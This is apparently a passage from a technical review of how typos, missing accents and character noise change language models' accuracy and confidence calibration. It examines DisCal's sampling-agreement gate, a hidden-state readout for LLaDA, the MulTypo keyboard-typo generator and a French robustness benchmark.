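| DisCal | 0.052 | 0.825 | 0.049 | 0.849 | 0.080 | 0.890 |

Sampling agreement was the best of the five existing measures on SVAMP and GSM8K. On GSM8K, it also had the highest AUROC of the five for all four models, though its lead over self-critique was negligible for GLM-Z1-9B (0.717 against 0.716). On AIME, token entropy ranked Skywork-7B's answers better than sampling agreement did, and self-critique ranked GLM-Z1-9B's answers better.

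Agreement also falls as noise increases, which makes it useful as a warning sign. When the share of damaged words rose from 10% to 30%, the average entropy of the five answers to a GSM8K problem rose from 0.24 to 0.42.

Token entropy did better than the probability of the boxed answer, with a clearly higher AUROC on GSM8K. This is consistent with the explanation above, because an average over the whole response includes the points where the model's interpretation of the problem was still unsettled. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that confidence in the final answer tokens correlated only weakly with accuracy, and that confidence in the last part of a response correlated better than confidence in the first.

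Semantic entropy uses five sampled answers, just as agreement does, so its poor result probably comes from how the answers are grouped. The program converts each answer into a vector with a language model and merges answers whose vectors are close. Numbers such as 65,000 and 70,000 may well end up in the same group, which hides the disagreement. If the program grouped only identical answers, the formula could never give a higher confidence than agreement does. For example, a three-to-two split would give 0.51 instead of 0.6. The result is therefore weak evidence about how semantic entropy would perform with a grouping suited to numbers.

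Larger models are somewhat better calibrated. When confidence was measured by token probability, DeepSeek's 14B model had an ECE of 0.275 on GSM8K, compared with 0.358 for the 7B model. On AIME, ECE was 0.472 for the 7B model, 0.456 for the 14B and 0.423 for the 32B.

### How DisCal lowers confidence

DisCal keeps the original confidence C and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. The model answers the same misspelled problem five times. H is the entropy of the five answers, and S is the share of the most frequent one:

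$$H=-\sum_{z}\pi(z)\log\pi(z),\qquad S=\max_z \pi(z)$$

Here π(z) is the share of the five runs that gave answer z. The corrected confidence is

$$\hat C=C\cdot\sigma(-3.11H+1.21S+0.90),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Five answers can split in only seven ways, so the gate has only seven possible values.

| Split of the five answers | H | S | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
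| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

One dissenting answer lowers the gate by about a third. The third and fourth rows show why the formula includes entropy as well as the largest share. In both, three of the five answers agree, but the gate is much lower when the other two differ from each other.

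Zhang and colleagues fitted the three numbers in the gate once, on GSM8K training problems with errors in 30% of the words and answers from the DeepSeek 7B model. They minimized the sum of the Brier score, a penalty for wrong answers that receive higher confidence than right ones, and a penalty for gaps between confidence and accuracy within bins, much like ECE. They then applied the same three numbers to the other models, problem sets and noise levels. The numbers still worked, which is a strength of the method, since the temperatures fitted to clean text for BERT often failed under noise.

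With Skywork-7B on GSM8K, the full method had an ECE of 0.059 and an AUROC of 0.824. Removing only entropy raised ECE to 0.195 and lowered AUROC to 0.758. Removing only S raised ECE to 0.186 but left AUROC at 0.824, so S helps set the level of confidence but doesn't help rank answers. Removing only the original token probability raised ECE to 0.117 and lowered AUROC to 0.816. This last version could be useful with commercial models that do not disclose their token probabilities.

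DisCal attaches its confidence to the first of the five answers, but S is the share of the most frequent answer, which may be different. If the first run answers 15 and the other four answer 12, the gate is 0.58, the same as if the first run had answered 12 and a later one 15. A gate based on how many runs match the first answer would distinguish these cases.

### Two examples

The paper's example with authentic typing errors is a problem about how much more likely, as a percentage, a person is to roll a number greater than 3 on a six-sided die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The misspelled version contains "numbre", "htan", "eh" and "nubmers". The expected answer is 25%, the difference between the two probabilities, 50% and 25%.

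The model's first answer was 25%, with a confidence of 0.9995. Over five runs it answered 25% three times and 100% twice. The largest share is therefore S = 0.6, and the entropy is

$$H=-0.6\log 0.6-0.4\log 0.4=0.673$$

The gate then follows:

$$\sigma(-3.11\times 0.673+1.21\times 0.6+0.90)=\sigma(-0.467)=0.385$$

Multiplying by 0.9995 gives 0.385, so in this case the correction lowered the confidence in a right answer. That is not necessarily a mistake, because confidence should reflect how often such answers are right, and near certainty is unjustified when the model's answer changes in two runs out of five.

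However, the typos probably did not cause the disagreement, because the correctly spelled question is itself ambiguous. An event with a probability of 50% is 25 percentage points more likely than one with a probability of 25%, but it is also twice as likely, or 100% more likely. Each of the model's answers fits a sensible reading. Zhang and colleagues list no answers to the clean version, so it is unclear whether those also disagreed.

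The same doubt applies to another of their examples. A man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases its value by 150%, and the task is to find his profit. The five answers were $65,000, −$10,000, $70,000 twice, and $195,000. Because they disagreed, DisCal reduced the confidence of the first answer from 0.95 to 0.06. The only visible typo turns "Josh" into "Jsh", but the answers differ over what the 150% refers to. Sampling agreement measures how stable an answer is, whatever the cause of any instability. It is therefore useful as a general warning, but disagreement on a misspelled problem is not evidence that the misspelling caused it.

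Checking whether the runs agree also misses some errors that typos cause. If a misspelling leads all five runs to the same misreading, H is zero and the gate stays at 0.89.

### Where the reported gains come from

*DisCal* reports in its abstract that its method reduces ECE by up to 39.21% and improves AUROC by up to 31.44%. Both figures are percentage points. The largest changes were both on AIME, where ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.080 for the DeepSeek 7B model, a relative reduction of 83%, and AUROC rose from 0.584 to 0.899 for GLM-Z1-9B.

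Both gains are measured against the probability of the boxed answer, which was among the weakest alternatives. Compared with plain sampling agreement, DisCal improves ECE by 0.092 and AUROC by 0.036 for the DeepSeek 7B model on GSM8K. For GLM-Z1-9B on the same problems, agreement had a slightly higher AUROC than DisCal, and token entropy had a slightly lower ECE. The comparison with agreement is inexact because the program scores agreement on the most frequent answer and DisCal on the first.

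DisCal has a further advantage in ECE because it is the only method in the comparison that was fitted to labelled noisy problems, while the others use their raw values. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports that as few as 50 labelled examples are often enough to recalibrate token probabilities on mathematics questions. A similar adjustment might bring the ECE of sampling agreement much closer to DisCal's. Simple rescaling would not change AUROC, so the differences in AUROC are a better guide to what DisCal adds.

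It is also unclear how much of the overconfidence on AIME is due to spelling. The main results and the full tables in the last appendix cover only noisy problems. A model can be badly overconfident on competition problems because they are hard, and the two causes are difficult to separate without results on correctly spelled versions. Several results point to difficulty as a cause. On AIME, the average entropy of the five answers was already 0.75 with errors in 10% of the words and rose only to 0.83 at 30%. DisCal lowered average confidence on AIME by 0.48 to 0.54 across the noise levels, compared with 0.19 to 0.27 on the easy SVAMP problems. Qwen2.5-32B, which has no special training in reasoning, had an ECE of 0.771 on AIME. If it was overconfident throughout, it solved at most 23% of the problems, and it probably could not have solved many of the others even with correct spelling.

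Part of DisCal's high AUROC on AIME may also come from recognising hard problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates two abilities that a single AUROC over many questions combines. On AIME problems, token certainty was only moderately good at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64. It was better at ranking across questions, where a comparable score ranged from 0.65 to 0.78.

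Spelling must still matter, because the kind of error makes a large difference on every problem set. *DisCal* reports results for each type of error, with errors in 30% of the words. The ECE values below are for token probability before and after the correction.

| Type of error | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: after | AIME: before | AIME: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.220 | 0.163 |
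| Deletion | 0.181 | 0.118 | 0.275 | 0.104 |
| Insertion | 0.490 | 0.134 | 0.463 | 0.066 |
| Substitution | 0.557 | 0.096 | 0.524 | 0.062 |

If the four versions contain the same AIME problems, difficulty cannot explain why ECE is 0.30 higher with substitutions than with swaps. One possible reason is that insertions and substitutions add symbols and digits, while swaps and deletions only rearrange or remove letters. The examples include "+sprint", "s9rint" and "Ja3es", and in one sentence the word "a" becomes a closing bracket. The program leaves the numbers in a problem unchanged, but it can add new digits next to them.

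This limits how far the headline result applies to ordinary typing. Typing "Hwo" for "How" is the mildest kind of error in the table, and few people type "s9rint". The ranking of error types may not hold elsewhere, since swaps reduced accuracy more than keyboard errors did in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. But Yadav and colleagues also found that real human misspellings reduced AUROC on GSM8K less than random swaps did, and Yu and colleagues' French benchmark uses a lower error rate and fixed answer options. All the noise in *DisCal* is simulated, except in the die problem.

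The correction improves calibration least when the errors are mild. With swaps on SVAMP, ECE only went from 0.116 to 0.114, although AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.90. Part of the reason may be that the gate prevents DisCal from reporting a confidence above 0.89, even when all five answers agree. If a strong model is right 97% of the time in such cases, DisCal makes it underconfident by at least 8 percentage points. A developer whose users make few typos would probably have to refit the gate on milder noise.

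The other drawback of DisCal is the computation it requires. It needs five complete chains of reasoning for every problem, and reasoning already makes up most of the text that such a model generates. Zhang and colleagues found large improvements as the number of runs rose from one to five, and little benefit beyond that. Because the runs are independent, a provider can avoid most of the delay by doing them in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

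## Human typing errors compared with random character swaps

Programs that corrupt characters at random can produce words such as "cuaF" or "s9rint", which few people would type. If human typos affect models less, experiments with random noise overstate the problem. Three recent papers compare artificial typos with human ones, but only one measures confidence, and only for one model on one set of problems.

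### Human misspellings in a diffusion model

Yadav and colleagues took their human errors from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, which has 3,212 single-word entries, and made their artificial errors by swapping characters. For the human errors, they replaced words in GSM8K problems with misspellings from the list at a rate of 0.6 per word. This changed only 15.9% of the words, presumably because most words are not on the list, but it affected every problem. The list contains no numerals, so the numerals in the problems did not change.

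| Input to LLaDA | Accuracy | AUROC of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.560 | 0.666 |
| Human misspellings | 0.765 | 0.633 |
| Swapped characters | 0.37 | 0.575 |

The swaps look far more harmful, but LLaDA solved many more problems with misspellings than without them. Misspelling a problem does not make it easier, so some other setting probably differed between the runs, such as the permitted length of the answers. The paper does not explain the result. Without a run on the correctly spelled problems under the same settings, one can't tell how much the human misspellings reduced accuracy, or how much of the gap between 0.765 and 0.37 is due to the type of error.

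The difference in AUROC is also uncertain. When Yadav and colleagues repeated the swaps with other random draws, one draw gave an AUROC of 0.626, almost the same as for human misspellings. At twice the severity, AUROC was 0.671, slightly above the value for clean text. Human misspellings may damage the ranking of answers less than random swaps do, but a difference of 0.058 from one draw of each kind is weak evidence for this.

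It is also unclear whether the two kinds of noise were equally severe. The paper treats human typing errors in 15.9% of words as comparable to a severity setting of 0.15 for swaps, but it does not define the unit of that setting. The two rates are close if 0.15 is a share of words, but the swaps were much more severe if it is a share of characters.

The test with human misspellings reports neither average confidence nor ECE, so it does not show whether LLaDA was overconfident.

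### Swaps that change the numbers

A swap can turn 15 cakes into 51, and then even a correct solution to the altered problem doesn't match the reference answer. Yadav and colleagues counted that only 46% of the prompts with swapped characters kept every numeral, although they describe the numerals as intact in their list of limitations.

The changed numbers could account for the entire loss of accuracy. If swaps did no harm when the numerals survived, accuracy on those prompts would stay at 0.560, and accuracy on the other 54% would have to be about 0.21 to bring the overall figure down to 0.372. That is plausible for problems whose numbers no longer match the reference answer. Separate accuracy figures for the two groups would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't give them.

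The paper does describe a second check, in which LLaMA 3 8B, a standard language model from Meta, compared each damaged problem with the original and judged whether the numbers and the question were unchanged. LLaMA passed 28% of the prompts, and LLaDA's accuracy on these was only 0.333. This is weak evidence that swaps do harm even when the problem stays the same, because the two checks barely agree. Their Cohen's kappa is 0.08, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how many prompts passed each check, this value implies that nearly half of the prompts LLaMA passed had a changed numeral.

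The ranking result depends less on changed numbers. AUROC was 0.550 on the prompts with intact numerals and 0.564 on the rest, so changed numbers do not explain why LLaDA's confidence ranked answers so poorly.

In an appendix, Yadav and colleagues indirectly tested the idea that LLaDA solves a coherent misreading of the damaged problem. For each wrong answer, they had the model rewrite the damaged problem in clean form and then solve its own version. It repeated its original mistake in 27% of cases, which fits this idea. It reached the correct answer in 23% and gave a different wrong answer in the remaining half. A stable misreading may therefore explain some of the errors, but probably not most of them. On average, the model recovered 74% of the original numerals in its rewrites, and in many prompts the rest may have been impossible to recover.

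### Predicting errors from internal states

LLaDA's confidence averaged 0.986 on right answers and 0.983 on wrong ones in that test. To find out whether the model's internal states distinguish the two more clearly, Yadav and colleagues built what they call a readout. For every token, LLaDA computes a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers from which it later derives its probabilities. The readout averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens into one vector, h̄, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

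$$r=\sigma(u\cdot\bar h+b)$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in DisCal's gate. Logistic regression fits the weights u and b on 200 damaged problems, each labeled by whether LLaDA's answer was right. LLaDA stays the same and doesn't need to generate any more text.

With human misspellings, the readout had an AUROC of 0.781, which was 0.148 higher than that of LLaDA's own confidence. With swapped characters, its AUROC was 0.665, a gain of 0.090. Temperature scaling could not have achieved these gains. If a system answers only the half of the swapped-character problems with the highest scores, 50.5% of its answers are right when it ranks problems by the readout, compared with 42.5% when it ranks them by LLaDA's confidence.

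The hidden states therefore contain information about correctness that the confidence does not reflect. Some of it comes from the question, since a hard or badly damaged question is more likely to be answered wrongly. A readout fitted only to the hidden states of the question had an AUROC of 0.647, while one fitted to those of the answer had 0.720, so the answer adds further evidence. Both readouts were fitted on clean as well as damaged problems, which is why the second figure is above 0.665.

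The readout learned from 200 labelled examples which patterns tend to accompany mistakes. LLaDA had no such labels, so the readout's results don't show that LLaDA itself can identify its wrong answers. Yadav and colleagues also shifted the hidden states in the direction that the readout associates with right answers and had LLaDA generate its answers again, but accuracy did not change. The information in the hidden states can help someone decide which answers to trust, but there is no evidence that the model could use it to correct itself.

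The readout is not very dependable either. Over four random draws of the swaps on GSM8K, its average gain was 0.073, and on one draw it did worse than LLaDA's confidence. It helped on five of eleven question sets and hurt on one, which tests what pronouns refer to. Answers were ranked better by sampling a second answer from LLaDA and checking whether it agreed with the first. This gave an AUROC of 0.711 on the swapped problems but roughly doubles the computation.

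Character swaps also lowered AUROC for LLaMA 3 8B, an autoregressive model, from 0.741 to 0.628. This drop was larger than that of the diffusion model LLaDA, but LLaMA's confidence still ranked answers better than LLaDA's under swaps. A readout raised LLaMA's AUROC to 0.721. There is no result for LLaMA with human misspellings.

### Generating typos from keyboard layouts

Lists of common misspellings mostly contain words that people do not know how to spell, so they are of little use for studying slips of the finger. Zhao and colleagues simulated such slips with MulTypo, a program that covers 12 languages in several scripts.

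Once the user has set a typo rate, MulTypo picks a word for each typo, favouring long words because people make more mistakes in them. It weights each word by the square root of its length, so "instructions", with 12 letters, is about 2.4 times as likely to be picked as "of". After adding a typo, it halves that word's weight to spread the typos over the text.

Next, MulTypo picks a position within the word. It never picks the first letter, since people rarely mistype it, and the weights of the other letters rise from 0.1 for the second to 0.2 for the last. Finally, it picks the kind of error. Insertions have a probability of 15.25%, because research on typing found them to be the least common, and substitutions, deletions and swaps have 28.25% each. In a substitution, the wrong letter comes from the key directly to the left or right of the correct one. Swaps can involve the space after a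 word, as when the German "der Teile" becomes "de rTeile".

MulTypo skips any word that contains a numeral or a number word. Taken literally, this rule also excludes "money", which contains "one", and "weight", which contains "eight", so MulTypo never misspells some words that are common in mathematics problems.

To check whether MulTypo's typos look human, Zhao and colleagues showed 30 sentences to at least 15 people per language. Half had typos from MulTypo and half had typos from a simpler program that ignores the keyboard. For English, participants judged 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural on average, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in all 12 languages except Arabic, where the simpler program scored slightly higher (6.6 against 6.0). Participants found the typos less natural as the typo rate increased from 10% to 40% and 70%.

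### What 18 models lost

Zhao and colleagues tested three families of open models, Gemma (Google), Qwen (Alibaba) and OLMo (Allen Institute for AI). Each family included three sizes, with a base version and an instruction-tuned version, further trained to follow requests, at each size. The models answered questions, solved mathematics problems and translated sentences. Their prompts included three worked examples, which also had typos. Translations were scored for quality and the other tasks for accuracy. The experiment did not measure confidence, so it provides no evidence about calibration.

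The drop in accuracy depended strongly on the task, as the contrast between sentence inference and mathematics shows. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, Qwen's accuracy fell from just over 50% to about 45% at a typo rate of 10%. On competition mathematics, accuracy generally declined as the typo rate increased.

Larger models lost a smaller share of their score in two of the three families. The table shows the loss for the instruction-tuned models at a typo rate of 10%, first as a share of the clean score and then in points, calculated from the published scores.

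| Family (billions of parameters) | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4, 12) | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo (1, 7, 13) | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen (1.7, 4, 8) | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

Typos lowered the scores of the largest and smallest Gemma models by almost the same number of points. The largest model's relative loss is smaller mainly because its score on clean text is much higher.

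Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust to typos. At a typo rate of 40%, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% on the mathematics problems. Tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions, although they also started from higher scores. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not narrow the gap between scores on clean and misspelled text.

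The differences between languages are less clear than the paper's summary of them. These are the relative losses at a typo rate of 10%:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | gain of 2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | gain of 0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
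| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in English and generally more robust in languages that use the Latin script. Gemma's results fit this conclusion well, but Qwen's losses were smaller in German, French, Russian and Arabic than in English. The mix of tasks also varied by language, which may explain some of the differences between languages. The Greek tests, for example, included no mathematics, the task on which typos did the most harm.

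### Whether simulated typos are too mild

Zhao and colleagues also compared MulTypo with human errors. They took pairs of original and altered words from Wikipedia's edit history and inserted the altered words into the test questions. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two tasks, averaged over up to four languages.

| Source of errors | Inference, 10% | Inference, 40% | Inference, 70% | Mathematics, 10% | Mathematics, 40% | Mathematics, 70% |
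|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring the keyboard | 56.3% | 48.8% | 40.7% | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Wikipedia edits | 57.7% | 50.2% | 38.8% | 53.3% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
| MulTypo | 55.8% | 49.3% | 43.2% | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |

MulTypo had the mildest effect of the three in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate, although the paper describes its effect as generally lying between the other two. If the Wikipedia edits represent real typing, MulTypo understates the harm typos do.

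But the Wikipedia edits are not all typos. Some, as Zhao and colleagues point out, replace a word with one of a different meaning, and no model can be expected to undo that. The difference may also arise partly because MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged. It is unclear from the paper whether the other two methods do the same. The three methods gave similar results on inference up to a rate of 40%, but diverged sharply on mathematics, where a changed number is most likely to change the answer. The advantage of realistic typos over random ones may therefore come more from intact numbers than from the keyboard model.

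*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) reports a result in the opposite direction from LLaDA's. It tested six open models on mathematics questions with several kinds of noise, and human errors were the most harmful. Misspellings from the same collection of Wikipedia edits lowered accuracy by about 8%, which was more than random punctuation marks did and more than typos that a program had chosen to mislead a model. The same doubt applies to this result, because some of the misspellings may have changed the question.

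Alavi and colleagues also had each model answer every question 25 times and took the most frequent answer. Voting raised accuracy under every condition, but the gap between clean and misspelled questions remained. Misspellings therefore seem to have changed the most frequent answer in many cases, since voting should have removed much of the gap if they had only made the answers more scattered. Checking how often sampled answers agree can miss this kind of error. The 25 answers could have been used to test this directly, but the paper reports only accuracy and flips from right to wrong answers.

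### What a realistic test must preserve

A typo test has to leave the task unchanged. For mathematics, this means keeping the numbers intact, as MulTypo and *DisCal* do. It also means not adding digits beside them, a rule that *DisCal* follows. Typos taken from lists of human errors need the same care, because a real human error can still change a question's meaning.

The errors should match those people leave in their text. Wikipedia's list covers spelling mistakes and MulTypo covers slips on a physical keyboard, but many users make both. Neither covers touchscreen typing, where autocorrection removes some errors and introduces others. An error rate of 10% is also easier to justify than 40% or 70%, because participants found even MulTypo's output less natural at those higher rates.

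By these standards, several of the most dramatic results come from unrealistic noise. Sun and colleagues searched for typos that would change BERT's answer. The highest levels of CharSwap left some Twitter messages close to unreadable. In *DisCal*, the error types with the largest calibration errors were insertions and substitutions, which can put digits and symbols inside words. Swaps may have lowered LLaDA's accuracy largely by changing numbers. This criticism applies less to BERT's overconfidence at the lowest level of CharSwap, although those errors were also random. The French benchmark by Yu and colleagues comes closer to realistic conditions because it derives its typos from the French AZERTY keyboard, and it also measures the probabilities that models give to each answer.

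## Missing accents, missing apostrophes and typos in French

People writing in French often leave out required accents and apostrophes. They type "jai" for "j'ai" ("I have") or "ecole" for "école" ("school"), and readers rarely have trouble understanding them. Yu and colleagues tested how such omissions and ordinary typos affect the accuracy and token-probability confidence of six open language models. They altered at most about one word in ten.

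### Three versions of each question

The benchmark consists of 4,200 triplets, each containing an original question, a lightly altered version and a more heavily altered one that keeps the lighter version's errors and adds at least one more. All three have the same correct answer. There are 600 triplets for each of seven tasks: rating a product review, judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, picking the most plausible continuation of a text, mathematics, picking the more moral of two actions, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Questions have two to five answer options.

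Each triplet contains only one kind of error:

| Error | Example | Words altered, lighter version | Words altered, heavier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing apostrophe | l'étui ("the case") → létui | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Missing accent | résultant ("resulting") → resultant | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Typo | sous-groupe ("subgroup") → sous-groume | 5.0% | 10.1% |

The rate for apostrophes is lower because fewer French words have an apostrophe to drop. For a typo, the program replaces one letter with a neighbouring one on the AZERTY keyboard. It never changes the first letter, skips words of fewer than four letters and rejects any typo that produces another common French word. In the rating test by Zhao and colleagues, French readers judged 9.6 of 15 sentences with keyboard-based typos natural, compared with 6.7 of 15 with simpler typos.

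The program also keeps the accents in a few words where removing them would produce a different word, such as "où" ("where"), which would become "ou" ("or"). People who type without accents don't make this exception, so the benchmark is slightly easier for the models than real French messages would be.

Yu and colleagues used two commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro, to check every altered question against its original for changes to the task or the correct answer. Human reviewers then checked a sample, and at the first attempt they and both models agreed on 98% of the randomly chosen versions. Only four triplets had to be replaced, so changes of meaning probably explain little of the results. Yu and colleagues set aside 840 triplets for fitting temperatures and used the other 3,360 for testing.

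### Probabilities for the options

The prompt lists the options with their codes and ends with the French for "The correct option is (". The program scores each code by the average log probability of its tokens and turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature-scaling formula at T = 1. With two options, scores of −0.2 and −1.6 give probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20.

The models choose an option without writing out any reasoning, so their confidence can't be inflated by an answer that already appears in their working, as may happen with reasoning models. This also means the results don't show how these models would behave if they reasoned first.

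### Confidence fell about as much as accuracy

The table compares the heavier versions with the originals. Changes in accuracy and confidence are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Change in accuracy | Change in average confidence | ECE, original and heavier | Change in Brier score | Change in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | −1.79 | −1.03 | 0.047, 0.056 | +0.0183 | +0.0271 |
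| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | −1.31 | −1.46 | 0.065, 0.060 | +0.0095 | +0.0180 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | −0.68 | −1.41 | 0.038, 0.046 | +0.0128 | +0.0235 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | −1.34 | −1.10 | 0.240, 0.242 | +0.0108 | +0.0065 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | −1.16 | −0.81 | 0.164, 0.168 | +0.0137 | +0.0177 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | −0.63 | −0.49 | 0.164, 0.166 | +0.0103 | +0.0238 |

Every model lost accuracy, and every model's Brier score and NLL got worse. The lighter versions already showed both trends. But the effects are small, and many are uncertain. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the accuracy loss is significant only for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the increases in Brier score and NLL are significant only for the three Qwen3 models. ECE rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and severity, but none of these changes is significant. Heavier versions also did not consistently have higher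 ECE.

ECE may have stayed nearly constant because the models became less confident as they made more mistakes, or because accuracy fell too little to affect ECE much. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level and its confidence does not change, ECE rises by as much as accuracy falls. Here, that rise would have been at most 0.018. The 95% intervals for the changes in ECE are between 0.014 and 0.021 wide, so the rise would have been hard to detect even if the models had not adjusted their confidence at all.

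Average confidence is more informative. It fell in all six models, by 1.05 points on average, while accuracy fell by 1.15 points. Confidence therefore fell about as much as accuracy, unlike in the experiments with BERT at mild noise or with misspelled mathematics problems. However, Yu and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for the changes in confidence, and one point of accuracy is only about 34 questions. The result also may not hold for heavier damage, where confidence would have to fall further to match accuracy.

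Qwen3-8B became more overconfident because its confidence fell less than its accuracy, whereas Qwen3-32B's confidence fell twice as much as its accuracy. Qwen3-32B was already underconfident on some tasks. In reading comprehension, for example, its accuracy was about 94% and its ECE about 0.10. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of only about 0.06 at that accuracy. The model's higher ECE on the altered questions therefore probably reflects more underconfidence, whereas BERT's problem was overconfidence.

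Confident mistakes hardly became more common either. Gemma-3-4B gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 on 24.6% of the original questions and 23.3% of the heavier versions. For Qwen3-32B, the rate was 2.8% on the originals and 2.5% on the heavier versions. In the other four models, it changed by less than half a point. The choice of model affects the rate of confident mistakes in French far more than whether users type their accents.

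### Typos do more harm than missing accents

The averages above combine three kinds of error with very different effects. The next table gives the change in accuracy on the heavier versions, in points, calculated from the published results for each task.

| Model | Missing apostrophes | Missing accents | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.7 | −0.6 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.7 | −0.7 | −2.5 |
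| Qwen3-32B | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.2 | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Missing accents and typos affect the same share of words, so the difference between them must have another cause. Yu and colleagues suggest that replacing a letter makes a word harder to recognise. A missing accent leaves the basic letters in place, and the models probably saw a lot of unaccented French in training. Missing apostrophes are harder to compare because they affect only half as many words.

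The losses also vary by task. With typos, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 67.5% in judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only from 66.9% to 63.8% in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with much larger losses in mathematics than in sentence inference. The difference may arise because the French benchmark protects the numbers and, with typos, the answer options of the mathematics questions, and because the models write no working in which a misreading could spread. But each of the French figures rests on only 160 questions, and some results go the other way. On the inference task, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy was almost four points higher with typos than without.

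### Larger models keep their accuracy but not their probabilities

In both families, larger models lost less accuracy, but the quality of their probabilities did not consistently hold up better. Qwen3-32B lost 0.68 points of accuracy and Qwen3-14B lost 1.31, but the larger model had the greater increase in both NLL (0.0235 against 0.0180) and Brier score.

The contrast is sharper for typos alone. Qwen3-8B lost more than four times as many points as Qwen3-32B, but its NLL rose only slightly more, by 0.055 compared with 0.050. These NLL figures are again calculated from the results for each task.

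This is possible because accuracy changes only when one option overtakes another, while NLL responds to any change in the probability of the correct option. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the answer may still be right, but −log p rises from 0.11 to 0.36. On the heavier versions, the probability of the correct option fell by an average of 1.53 percentage points in Qwen3-32B and 1.42 in Qwen3-14B. So the larger model's accuracy was more stable than the smaller model's, but its probabilities were not.

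Of the two larger Gemma models, Gemma-3-27B lost less accuracy than Gemma-3-12B, but its NLL increased more. The NLL order is reversed for the Brier score, possibly because of a few very confident mistakes, which weigh more heavily in NLL. The uncertainty intervals overlap for both pairs of models, and Yu and colleagues did not test the differences between models directly. The evidence shows that larger models' better accuracy doesn't guarantee more stable probabilities, but it doesn't show that their probabilities are less stable.

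The smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, had the smallest increase in NLL because its probabilities were already poor on the original questions, not because it was robust to typos. Its NLL on those questions was 1.123, barely better than the 1.179 it would have scored on this mixture of tasks by giving every option the same probability. It answered 62% of the questions correctly, but its overconfidence raised its NLL.

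### Which answers flip

More answers changed than the small losses of accuracy suggest, because some went from wrong to right. In the heavier version, Qwen3-32B changed its answer to 4.5% of the questions: 2.4% went from right to wrong, 1.7% from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Qwen3-32B lost less accuracy than Qwen3-14B, and nearly half of that difference came from its larger number of lucky corrections. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for altering test questions, found the same effect on English science questions. One kind of alteration, based on easily confused words, left every model's accuracy almost unchanged but changed about fifty of each model's answers. Those figures do not measure the models' confidence.

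To find out which answers are vulnerable, Yu and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form and divided them into four equal groups by margin, the difference in probability between the two most likely options. In the heavier version, the group with the smallest margins contained 94% of Qwen3-32B's flips from right to wrong. The share was 63% for Gemma-3-4B and between 83% and 87% for the other models.

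Most of this follows from the model picking the most probable answer. A slight shift in the probabilities can reverse a choice between 0.51 and 0.49, but not one between 0.95 and 0.03. In one mathematics question, 30,000 had to be divided by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3-14B correctly chose 300 in the original and the lighter version, but switched to another option when one more word lost its accents, although all the numbers were intact. A test of accuracy alone would not have shown that the probability of the correct answer had already changed in the lighter version.

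*Bits or permutations?* (2026) found a similar pattern after changing the order of the options instead of the spelling. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave different answers in 72% of comparisons when its best two options were close, and in none when they were far apart. The paper cautions that this relation is partly built in, for the reason just given. The relation also weakened when the model's weights were rounded to save memory, and even answers with wide margins could then change.

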